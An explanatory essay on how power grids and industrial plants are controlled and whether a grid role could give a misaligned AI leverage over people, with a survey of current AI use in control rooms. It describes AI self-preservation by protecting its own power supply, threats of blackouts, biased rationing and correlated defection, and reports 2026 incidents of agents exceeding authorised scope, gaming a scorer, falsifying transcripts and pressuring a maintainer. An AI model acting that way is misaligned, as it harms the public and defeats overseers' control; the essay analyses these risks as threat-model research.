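# Automated grid operation and industrial control as a source of leverage for misaligned AI

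## How is a power grid run, and what already runs without people?

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that supplies electricity to customers. An organisation called the system operator balances supply and demand on the high-voltage part, known as the transmission grid. Its staff work around the clock in a control room, with several layers of software and automatic equipment between them and the power stations. In recent years this software has started to include AI systems, mostly in an advisory role.

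One worry about this development is that a role in running the grid might give leverage to a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Leverage here means the ability to make people concede something because refusing would harm them more than they can bear before they regain control. The amount of leverage depends first on what there is to take over, and a good part of grid operation has run without people for decades.

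### Balance, frequency and voltage

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so at every moment generators have to produce what consumers draw plus what the lines lose as heat. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs ease the problem, but they act as consumers when they charge and as generators when they discharge, and a person or an automated system has to decide when to switch between the two.

Most power stations make alternating current with a heavy spinning rotor, and all the rotors on one synchronous network turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency, the number of cycles per second, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares each synchronous network to a single large machine whose speed is the frequency.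 When consumers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy and the rotors slow down; when consumers draw less, the rotors speed up.

If generators did not respond to a shortfall, supply and demand would eventually balance again, because many motors use less power as they slow down. But NERC warns that the new balance could lie at a very low frequency and bring cascading outages or complete collapse. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide from a US national laboratory, that in the United States a drop in frequency of less than 1 per cent is enough to start cutting off customers automatically.

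Voltage differs between substations, while frequency is practically the same across a network. Operators therefore use frequency to judge whether the whole system is short of power, and voltage to help locate strain on the network. Voltage in one region can sink towards collapse even while the grid's frequency stays at exactly 50 Hz. A low voltage reading usually means heavily loaded lines or a shortage of reactive power nearby. Reactive power is the part of alternating current that flows back and forth to sustain magnetic fields in motors and transformers without doing any net work. It travels poorly over distance, so operators correct voltage close to the problem, by switching local equipment or drawing on a nearby generator.

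### The layers of control

Several layers of control keep these quantities within limits. They overlap in time, and each slower one relieves the faster one beneath it.

| Layer | Time scale | What happens automatically | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Fractions of a second | A local device disconnects equipment when readings pass a set limit | Engineers choose the limits in advance; operators usually decide when equipment returns to service |
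| Generator response | Immediate, up to about a minute | Rotors give up stored energy, then governors raise or lower output | Which generators run, and how much spare capacity they keep |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to about ten minutes | Control-room software sends correction signals to selected generators | Dispatchers make further adjustments by hand and call on reserves |
| Economic dispatch | About every five minutes | Software finds the cheapest outputs that respect the limits of the lines | Dispatchers check the inputs and override results they distrust |
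| Day-ahead scheduling | The day before | Software proposes which generators to start and when | Staff settle forecasts, reserve levels and maintenance outages |

A protection relay works from its own measurements. If a tree touches a line, the relay detects the abnormal current and trips a circuit breaker, typically in about a tenth of a second. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (the computers that monitor and move physical equipment) that devices of this kind usually carry local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Under-frequency relays protect the whole system in the same way. When frequency falls to a set level, they cut off a block of customers, and if it keeps falling they cut off more, until demand matches the remaining supply. Planners decide long beforehand which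 districts will lose power, and nobody in the control room makes that choice at the time.

### The first seconds after a power station fails

Load shedding of that sort is the last resort. The generators respond first, and their initial response is purely physical. A spinning rotor stores kinetic energy and resists changes in speed, a property engineers call inertia. They express it as an inertia constant, the number of seconds a generator could deliver its rated power from that stored energy alone. Denholm and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 seconds for typical power plants.

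From this constant follows the rate at which frequency begins to fall when a generator drops out:

**df/dt = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × H × S)**

Here ΔP is the lost power in megawatts, f₀ is the nominal frequency, H is the average inertia constant in seconds, and S is the combined rating of the generators still online, in megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts for this purpose). H × S is the total energy in the rotors. The 2 is there because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so losing 1 per cent of the energy reduces the speed by only half a per cent.

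If a 50 Hz system with 50,000 MVA online and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 1,000 MW of generation, the formula gives an initial frequency fall of (1,000 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 50,000) = 0.125 Hz per second. The same result follows from the energy stored in the rotors, which is 200,000 megawatt-seconds. In the first second, consumers draw 1,000 megawatt-seconds that no turbine has replaced, or half a per cent of the stored energy. Because that energy varies with the square of rotor speed, the rotors slow by about a quarter of a per cent, and frequency falls in the same proportion, by 0.125 Hz.

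If nothing else responded, the frequency of such a system would fall by half a hertz in four seconds. Most US grids begin automatic load shedding after a drop of about that size. To prevent it, a person would have to notice the drop, work out that a power station has gone offline, choose a replacement, send an instruction and wait for a valve to move, all within those four seconds. Most control-room systems collect their readings one after another in a round that takes two to six seconds, according to NERC, so the frequency could fall most of the way to the threshold before the screen showed any change.

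Denholm and colleagues consider a smaller system of thirty identical 1,000 MW generators running at 60 Hz, one of which fails. Frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second, which gives the grid about two seconds to respond. Motors slow as the frequency falls, and this extends the time to 2.2 seconds. The grid would have roughly one second if the loss were twice as large and more than six if it were half as large.

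Frequency changes more slowly in large networks after a disturbance of a given size. *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, includes a recording of the sudden loss of a link that was exporting 1,000 MW from France to Britain. This left the continental system with surplus power, so its frequency rose at 0.010 to 0.017 Hz per second and settled 0.043 Hz higher. That rate is about a tenth of the one in the worked example, for a disturbance of the same size. If the inertia constant was also 4 seconds, the formula implies between 370,000 and 625,000 MVA of spinning plant. ENTSO-E uses the loss of 3,000 MW as its standard test for continental Europe and does not regard lower inertia as critical for it, as long as the system does not split. A large network therefore allows more time to respond, though still only seconds,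 and a region that separates from the rest loses that benefit.

The governor, a speed controller on each generator, acts during those seconds. The classic version had two metal balls on a spinning shaft. When the shaft slowed, the balls dropped inwards and a lever opened the steam valve. Electronic sensors have largely replaced the balls, but the valves and the turbines behind them are still mechanical and take time to respond, and inertia covers the delay.

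Engineers describe a governor's sensitivity by its droop, the change in frequency that would move a generator through its full range of output. A typical droop is 5 per cent, which is 2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz system. In the worked example, the grid loses 2 per cent of the capacity online. If every remaining generator had such a governor and room to increase output, frequency would settle roughly 0.05 Hz low. In real systems it falls further, because some generators are already at full output and cannot respond.

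Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and add none of this natural inertia, which makes the formula's denominator smaller. They can also react many times faster than a steam valve if their controls are set up for it. Denholm and colleagues conclude that this faster response can offset much of the lost inertia, and the response is automatic either way.

### From seconds to the next day

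Governors stop the fall and leave the frequency slightly off. Bringing it back is the job of automatic generation control, a program in the control room that recalculates every few seconds how far its area is out of balance. The measure is called area control error. Leaving out small corrections for faulty meters and for clock drift, NERC defines it as

**ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)**

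where interchange is the flow to neighbouring areas, counted as negative when power comes in, and B is the area's agreed share of the duty to support frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. By convention B is negative. In NERC's example an area has bought 300 MW, is in fact drawing 310, and has a B of −50, while frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW. The second takes off −5, which leaves −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is high, because it is leaning on its neighbours by more than the high frequency excuses. The program then sends selected generators a signal to go up or down, or a new target in megawatts.

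All of this happens without anyone making a decision. The person at the desk, often called the dispatcher, watches the error and steps in when the automatic corrections reach their limit, for instance by calling on reserves that can start within minutes.

Dispatch means deciding how much each power station, battery or flexible consumer produces or uses, and instructing it accordingly. In many organised electricity markets, a program recalculates this about every five minutes. It takes the offers or costs of all the units, a forecast of demand for the next interval and the limits of the transmission lines, and looks for the cheapest combination within those limits. The calculation is far too large for a person to do in five minutes, but dispatchers can still change the inputs. A dispatcher who thinks the forecast has missed an approaching storm can correct it, and one who doubts that a particular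 unit will deliver can order another to run.

A large steam plant may need many hours to start, so the system operator decides the day before which generating units to switch on. This day-ahead scheduling uses a similar but larger optimisation. The result depends on choices about how much reserve to hold, which lines may go out for repair and how far to trust the weather forecast.

These scheduling choices also affect the fast layers of control. Denholm and colleagues explain that a generator contributes inertia only if it is online, and that it contributes the same amount at 600 MW as at 1,000 MW. Its governor can help only if the generator has spare capacity. So the schedule fixed on Tuesday afternoon largely determines how fast frequency would fall after a sudden loss of supply on Wednesday morning, and how much automatic response would be available to stop the fall.

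### SCADA, the energy management system and the control room

Operators in the control room monitor and control remote equipment through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A central server requests readings from small computers at the substations, over telephone lines, fibre, radio or satellite, and displays them. The same channels carry commands to the substations, such as one to open a breaker. NIST describes a typical layout with a second control centre as backup, but adds that such redundancy may not be enough against a deliberate attack.

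Raw meter readings are a poor guide to action because they arrive at slightly different moments, some meters are wrong, and some places have none. The energy management system therefore uses a state estimator, which looks for the set of voltages and flows that obeys the laws of circuits and comes closest to the measurements. Starting from that estimate, another program simulates losing major components one at a time and lists the cases in which something else would overload. Operators use this list to check that they are keeping the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. Automatic generation control usually runs in the same system.

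The slides in *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) list the steps that follow in a control room. Staff take a measurement, check whether it is out of bounds and why, work out what will happen if the abnormal condition persists, compare ways to relieve it, and then issue an operating instruction. Software helps with nearly every step, but a certified operator issues the instruction, and Choi, Jain and Zhang insist that an operator should still do so when AI makes the recommendations.

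### The same pattern inside a plant

Refineries, chemical works, water treatment plants and power stations have a similar control stack on a smaller site. The lowest layer is the control loop, in which a sensor measures something such as temperature, a controller compares it with the desired value (the set point), and an actuator moves a valve to correct the difference. A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, can run many of these loops, and in some processes each cycle takes only milliseconds. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet such timing reliably, which is why these processes use automatic controllers.

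A distributed control system links the controllers at one site. A supervisory level sends them set points and collects their data, and plant operators watch from their own control room. At a power station, the system also exchanges data with the grid's SCADA so that output follows demand.

Many large plants run optimising software above their basic control loops. The usual form, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast its behaviour minutes or hours ahead. It then adjusts dozens of set points together to keep production close to its most profitable limits without crossing them. Refineries have used it since about 1980. Operators can switch it off, and the loops then keep running with the last set points or with values entered by hand.

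A plant's safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a fixed threshold, which makes it the plant's counterpart to the protection relay. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate so that a fault in the ordinary controls could not disable it. Some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device, and NIST notes that the safety functions must then still meet the same international standard. How much protection this separation gives against a misbehaving controller depends on which of these designs the plant uses.

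Control engineers call any loop with feedback "closed", so a thermostat counts. When applied to AI, "closed-loop" instead means that the AI sends commands to equipment itself, whereas advisory AI makes recommendations and a person acts on them.

### Where judgement comes in

The power industry has also long used AI in a broad sense. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a talk from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, Kroposki traces it back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied if-then rules taken from human specialists. He divides the operator's work into day-ahead scheduling, dispatch during the day and emergency operation, and says people most need help in emergencies.

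Kroposki puts a flood of alarms at a thousand an hour, or one every three or four seconds, which leaves operators little time to consult the rules. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts 1,926 pages in the NERC standards alone, and several thousand with regional and company manuals. In practice, operators rely on their experience of similar situations, check the remedy against a simulation if there is time, and act. Emergencies also seem to be getting more common, at least in North America, where the highest level of energy emergency alert, which signals an actual shortage, went from 6 cases in 2017 to 25 in 2023.

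Choi and colleagues found that, as of May 2024, decisions still rested mainly with the operators because the available technology was not good enough to take over. Better software could remove that barrier. A language model would add little to a relay that must act within a tenth of a second, or to a governor, whose task a simple mechanical device can perform. An AI system would more plausibly gain a role in forecasting, scheduling, dispatch and the handling of emergencies, where there are minutes or hours to think and more than one defensible answer. From there it could influence the automatic equipment without having to act as quickly. It could affect how much inertia and reserve that equipment has to work with and, if people let it draft or approve settings, the limits at which the equipment acts.

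## Why would control of the grid give a misaligned AI power over people?

An AI that schedules generators or recommends emergency measures gains power over people only if they depend on the equipment it influences and cannot quickly take back control of it. The two essays that most shaped this worry, by Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, are about automation in general and do not mention power grids. Later writers added the grid as an example.

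### The general argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) argues that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Training searches through enormous numbers of strategies and keeps those that perform well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well because good work would earn it more responsibility. At first such systems would look harmless and make themselves useful, for instance by giving sensible advice so that more people consult them. As reliance grew, society would reach "the point where we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems would then gain more by breaking with their operators than by cooperating. Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems fail and their failure disrupts others.

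He does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Developers modify successful systems gradually, so they might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any system is clever enough to behave well merely to serve its own goals. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinated against people, setting aside why they might. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computers that trained it could then supply 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Companies would put these copies to work throughout the economy. The copies would mostly behave well until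 they had a chance to win together, much as a discontented population puts off revolt until it has a promising chance of success.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for misaligned AIs by switching off their servers, but he thinks the AIs could find other servers out of reach, for example by recruiting human allies to rent them. Once the AIs had enough destructive potential, people would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Control of a grid could give an AI that potential without weapons of its own, because it could respond to a shutdown attempt with a blackout.

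In a 2023 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks predicted that the shrewdest agents would "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids", which would make them harder to deactivate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a scenario from a British government paper in which people notice the problem only after the AI has control of critical infrastructure. Gizmodo judged this highly unlikely with the technology of the time, and cited the linguist Emily Bender, who considers such warnings irresponsible because they draw attention away from harms that people could address now.

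### Why many systems might turn at once

One misbehaving AI system in one control room is a local problem. The threat becomes serious if many AI systems turn against their operators at about the same time, for instance because they are copies of one model. This is called correlated defection.

Karnofsky and Christiano describe different ways this could happen. Karnofsky's AIs make plans together, perhaps by email. Christiano's systems need not communicate. Each one behaves well as long as that serves its goals, and if they all judge their positions in a similar way, the same crisis can lead them all to stop behaving well at once. Copies of one model are especially likely to do this because they have the same learned parameters and tend to respond alike to similar inputs. However, copies at different utilities would receive different data and instructions, which would make their behaviour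 less uniform. A commenter on Christiano's essay adds that AIs could avoid much of the effort that cooperation takes among humans, since they could merge their goals or become clones of one another.

The chance that many AIs defect together depends heavily on how correlated their behavior is. Suppose, for illustration, that ten control rooms each use an AI with a 1 in 100 chance of defecting in a given year. If the AIs behave independently, the chance that all ten defect in the same year is 1 in 100 billion billion. If they are copies that react to the same trigger, it could be as high as 1 in 100.

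The N-1 rule gives little protection here, since a flaw in every copy of a program may affect many components at once. The same problem arises when a company uses one AI to supervise another. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layers of protection against AI failure help only to the extent that they do not fail under the same conditions. A supervising AI that is a copy of the one it watches might add very little protection.

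### Three kinds of leverage

**Withholding supply** is the most direct kind of leverage. The AI threatens to cut off electricity, or cuts it off and refuses to restore it until people concede. This works only while the AI can still prevent or end the harm, because otherwise people would gain nothing by giving in. A wide blackout would also endanger the AI's own electricity supply.

**Choosing who receives supply** is a subtler form of leverage. In a shortage, an AI that decides which districts lose power could favour cooperative officials or companies while the grid as a whole kept working. Outsiders might mistake its choices for ordinary rationing, and people who still had electricity would have less reason to challenge the arrangement. This leverage exists only in a shortage, whether genuine or created by the AI, because in normal conditions every customer draws what they need.

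**Protecting its own supply** means preventing people from cutting power to the data centres where the AI runs. Control-room commands can keep a line in service, but they cannot stop a technician at the data centre from opening a switch by hand. People's dependence on the AI may protect it better than any command. If the grid ran badly without the AI, staff would hesitate to turn it off even if it had never threatened anyone, which is the situation Hendrycks had in mind. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano described a similar trap in which people have delegated so much work to AI systems that they have no alternative to them, and the systems are strong enough to block any attempt to reverse the change.

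All three depend, to different degrees, on the AI's goals, its authority to send commands, how many control rooms it works in, and how slowly people recover.

| Kind of leverage | Goals of its own | Authority | Presence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding supply | It must want something that people can concede | Commands to generators or switches | Many control rooms, so that neighbours cannot fill the gap | Slow enough to make refusal unbearable, probably many days |
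| Choosing who receives supply | It must favour some recipients for its own purposes | Rationing decisions, or advice that operators seldom check | One region may be enough | People must be slow to notice the bias and to replace the AI |
| Protecting its own supply | It must value staying in operation | Control of the lines that serve its data centres | The few control rooms responsible for those lines | Long enough for it to move elsewhere or become indispensable |

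### Goals of its own

In HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University gives an example without such goals. During a heatwave unlike anything in its training data, a grid-balancing algorithm calculates that cutting off a region is the best available choice, and the decision causes further failures. The harm could be severe, but the algorithm is a narrow optimiser that makes no demands, so nobody could end the outage by conceding something to it. It also would not resist if operators overrode it.

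The AI systems that run grids may mostly have narrow goals. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expects the next five years to bring many systems that each pursue a narrow goal, such as managing a power grid, rather than one superintelligent AI. If so, the main danger is malfunction, because an AI can gain leverage only if it can connect its role in running the grid to some wider aim.

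AI agents repeatedly exceeded the scope their developers had authorised in 2026. The best-documented case began in July, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks, and in related projects some risked their own results to gather information for the group.

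This is relevant to correlated defection, because OpenAI's agents, though started separately, organised themselves on a large scale without being asked. It is weaker evidence of goals that would make an AI seek power over people. According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They also acted within days, whereas the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario behave well for years. The agents did make some effort to hide what they were doing, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

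Other cases are just as hard to interpret. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a security test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it very difficult to get the model to stop, even after telling it that real people were involved. In another case, a smaller Anthropic model that was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. In the first case, the model persisted in pursuing an assigned objective, while the second looks more like carelessness. Industry critics quoted by AP blame many of the events in the timeline on the companies' lax security.

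The number of incidents is also uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. California sued OpenAI in November and alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, of which OpenAI had made 27 public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested those allegations, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training produced those motives. Until someone does, the incidents are good evidence that agents ignore limits in pursuit of a task, but we can't infer much from them about what agents would do with a lasting position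 of trust.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Operators who seldom reject an advisory AI's recommendations have handed it much of the decision, even though it cannot open a breaker itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI in critical infrastructure, lists automation bias (relying too heavily on a machine's output) as one way people lose effective control while keeping formal authority. The survey adds that speed and opaque reasoning make it harder to intervene during an incident. When many alarms sound at once, an operator may have little choice but to accept a recommendation.

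An AI that only advises grid operators has limited influence. It could bias a rationing plan for months if nobody checked the pattern of cuts. It could hardly keep a city dark this way, because the operators would stop following its advice as soon as they saw the result. To withhold supply, an AI would therefore need either closed-loop authority, which lets it act without an operator's approval, or access that its operators never gave it.

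### How large an attack would have to be

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 paper by Matthew van der Merwe for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that human attackers using AI would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is 700 million person-days without power, roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid. One ten-thousandth of that total would be equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

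Van der Merwe looked at attacks that damage important equipment and attacks that start a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. In both cases, he found that the main constraint was the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical skill. Leading states may already have that capacity, but fear of retaliation appears to deter them outside open conflict. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier.

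These estimates concern outside attackers, who have to get into many organisations, learn how each network behaves and keep their preparations secret everywhere until they act. An AI with closed-loop control over dispatch would already have access and knowledge through its job, and copies of it working in several control rooms could act at the same moment. Such an AI would therefore have part of the coordination in place, but only for the networks it was authorised to operate.

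Those networks might cover only a small part of the country. The United States has about 3,300 utilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but most deliver power locally, and far fewer organisations balance the transmission grid. Even so, many separate organisations would have to choose the same model and give it closed-loop authority before it controlled much of the country's grid. Control over dispatch would also not normally include control over the protection relays.

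An authorised role makes a large disturbance easier to start, but it does not make a week-long blackout much more likely. The outage has to last about a week to reach GovAI's $100 billion, and staff would meanwhile be trying to remove the AI and restore supply, if necessary by hand. They would know where they had installed the AI, whereas they might have to search for an outside intruder. An AI that had also secretly gained access to other systems would be harder to remove, but it would then face the same coordination problem as any other intruder.

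The threat of retaliation that restrains states may not restrain an AI, because it has no territory or population to defend. But it depends on its servers, and attacking openly would give people a strong reason to shut them down.

### What a day without power costs

GovAI's estimate yields a rough yardstick:

**$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) = about $143 per person per day**

The total damage depends heavily on how quickly power is restored. If half of the 100 million people regain power after one day and the other half after three, the outage lasts 200 million person-days and causes about $29 billion in damage at the same rate. At that rate, $10 billion in damage corresponds to 70 million person-days, or ten million people without power for a week. A single large system operator can serve that many people, so an AI might cause $10 billion in damage without working in many control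 rooms.

Losses from a blackout vary from day to day, although the yardstick counts every day the same. Some losses come at once, such as a ruined batch in a factory or a day's trade that shops never recover. Others start small and grow as hospital generators run out of fuel, water towers empty and food spoils at home. Losses also depend on how many other people are affected. A blacked-out town can get fuel, repair crews and drinking water from its neighbours, but if 100 million people lose power together, most of those neighbours need help themselves.

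The $29 billion figure depends heavily on how costs grow during an outage. In GovAI's scenario, a week without power costs $1,000 per person. If costs grew with the square of the duration, one day would cost about $20 per person and three days about $184, and the staggered recovery would cost $10 billion. If instead half of the $1,000 fell on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over the other six, the same recovery would cost $58 billion. Both curves are illustrative, and a real outage would combine features of the two.

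Larger estimates include more of these indirect effects. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. Ports close, water supplies suffer as electric pumps fail, and more people die as health and safety systems break down. According to Insurance Journal, the scenario's total loss was $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most extreme version. At $143 per person per day, $243 billion equals about 18 days without power for everyone affected. Fortune (2015) noted that Lloyd's did not consider such an attack especially likely.

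### What people would refuse

The ability to cause damage does not guarantee leverage, because people deciding whether to concede would compare the harm they expect before they regain control with the harm of giving the AI what it wants. Conceding may be worse than it looks, because an AI that has won one concession with a threat can repeat the threat.

Past blackouts suggest that populations can bear a great deal. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several and found no significant civil unrest. He adds that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. Ukraine has kept fighting through years of Russian attacks on its grid, even though Semafor reported daily power cuts of 12 hours or more in Kyiv and other cities, in some cases for days at a time. But Ukraine's system operator was still rationing electricity, and its head said there had been no uncontrolled shutdown of the whole system since 2022.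 Rationing lets people charge batteries, pump water and plan around the cuts, which they could not do in a week-long total blackout.

An AI's leverage would therefore depend partly on how much it asked for. If it demanded lasting control over a government, people would have reason to endure a very damaging blackout while engineers worked to remove the AI. They would be more likely to give in if it asked them to leave one data centre running for another month, especially if refusing meant a night without heating for millions of people. A patient AI could also make a series of such requests, each less harmful to grant than to refuse, and use the time to become harder to replace.

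## How much of grid operation do AI systems handle today?

How much leverage an AI could gain from running a grid depends partly on whether it can send commands to equipment and how many control rooms it works in. Today's AI systems have little authority to command equipment. They mostly forecast, look things up and make recommendations. The clearest report of an AI commanding power stations and lines comes from a single Chinese county. Automation has gone further with batteries and flexible consumers, which software often controls directly, though much of that software doesn't use AI.

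### Forecasts and planning studies

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that power companies use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and poor records hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a forecasting partnership between Google and the utility Santee Cooper, alongside a New York audit that warns of growing dependency on AI.

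Staff decide how many generators to schedule, but a demand forecast that is too low could lead them to schedule too few for the next day. This influence is limited because operators learn actual demand within hours and would notice if forecasts kept missing in one direction.

Engineers are also increasingly using AI in the studies they do before connecting a new power station or data centre. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes work on this by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ERCOT, the Texas system operator. Amazon launched a set of AI agents for the same purpose in September 2026 and claims that they cut some data preparation at Duke Energy from two weeks to hours, as reported in IT Masters Mag's *Google, Nvidia y AWS usan AI para optimizar la red eléctrica*. These studies shape the future grid but give an AI no control over its current operation.

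In Hindustan Times' *‘Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance’*, India's power minister says the government is still exploring AI for forecasting and grid management, and another minister wants human oversight to remain central.

### Advice in the control room

The California Independent System Operator coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Every day, owners of power stations and lines ask it for permission to take equipment out of service, usually for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot in which language models look for anomalies in these requests, work out which parts of the grid they affect and suggest next steps. Operators still make the final decision.

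Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the tool now runs in production. He is an executive at OATI, which supplies the tool, and was writing about a 2026 panel where the California ISO also presented the project. He puts the daily workload at more than 500 requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment, which take analysts about 40 hours to review, or between three and four minutes each. Each night the tool analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or less than a second each.

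Reviewers would save little time if they rechecked every request as thoroughly as before, so much of the time saved must come from looking less closely at requests the tool doesn't flag. For those requests, the tool effectively makes the decision. This power is still modest, because the tool cannot switch anything off and the operators' own simulations of possible failures should reveal a dangerous combination of outages before it causes harm.

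Other American projects are further from live use. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an assistant, also called GridMind, in which several AI agents divide the work. One schedules generators, for example, and another simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that could fail. Language models coordinate the agents, while established engineering programs do the calculations. Argonne's researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5. It only makes recommendations, and Argonne does not claim that any utility has put it into operation.

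Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with Amazon on tools for fast-moving emergencies, such as deciding where to shut off power during a wildfire. AZoM reports that the partners will test the tools in PNNL's own operating centre, a research facility, and that operators would still make the decisions. The tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, because language models alone make too many mistakes. At the panel Khuhro describes, PNNL's Alex Anderson said that language models invent data categories and sometimes ignore instructions.

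PNNL's researchers also note that data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, faster than anyone in a control room can react. An AI that briefs an operator can help in the minutes that follow, but an automatic system has to handle the change itself. As such loads grow, utilities will have more reason to let software act without an operator's approval, whether or not that software uses AI.

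The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has developed an alarm assistant called aLLarMa. Operators can ask it in plain English which alarms matter and how they relate to one another. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents it as a public demonstration. A 2026 update added basic suggested actions, which the tool cannot carry out. But when many alarms go off at once, a tool that ranks them has considerable influence over which ones the operator attends to.

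### Drafting plans for people to approve

Some systems go beyond advice and prepare a plan that a person only has to approve. EPRI is developing one called Raphson for engineering studies. The engineer sets an objective, and Raphson writes a scope of work for approval, runs batches of simulations and produces a report. EPRI gives the example of an agent that studies how protection relays work together and updates their settings, though it describes its protection work as experimental.

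Relay settings deserve particular care because relays are among the few parts of the grid that operate independently of the control room. If the engineer who approves the settings only skims an AI's draft, the AI has influenced how those relays operate.

A project led by Siemens Energy would use AI to generate safe options for switching, which means opening and closing connections to steer power around a congested line. The AI would rank the options by risk, and operators would review a recommendation before anyone acted on it. The project is one of 278 that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 under its Genesis Mission, an AI research programme. According to POWER Magazine, nearly all the awards are for a first phase, meant to find out whether an approach works. However, the project's title includes the phrase "autonomous topology control at scale", which suggests its developers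 hope AI will eventually control switching autonomously.

### China's dispatch systems

State Grid, the state-owned company that runs the grid in most of China, has gone further, by its own account. Its main AI model, Guangming, has about a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and handles several kinds of data. *State Grid's 'AI + Guangming Foundation Model'* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CRI, says the model is used at State Grid's headquarters and 27 provincial-level subsidiaries, in more than 600 applications. These range from construction planning to customer service, so the total is a poor measure of how much grid operation the model handles.

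In Shanghai, State Grid has built an energy management system on Guangming that helps to regulate frequency and respond to faults, and controls customers' devices to within seconds. CRI does not say whether Guangming sends those commands itself or supplies forecasts to conventional control software. The difference matters a great deal for correlated defection because Guangming is used in more parts of a national grid company than any other model described here. If it also had closed-loop authority in each of them, it would have both the wide deployment and the direct control that a misaligned AI would most need.

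In Jiaxing, a city south-west of Shanghai, State Grid uses an AI system named Qihang. The company calls it a virtual chief dispatcher, but China Daily, which is also state-owned, describes it as an auxiliary system that helps a human dispatcher. Qihang detects anomalies, makes phone calls, drafts the tickets that authorise work and sends out repair orders. After a typhoon came ashore in July 2025, a dispatcher used it to deal with a tripped line. State Grid claims that Qihang cut the time spent looking up information by 30 per cent in a pilot and made critical operations more than 40 per cent more efficient.

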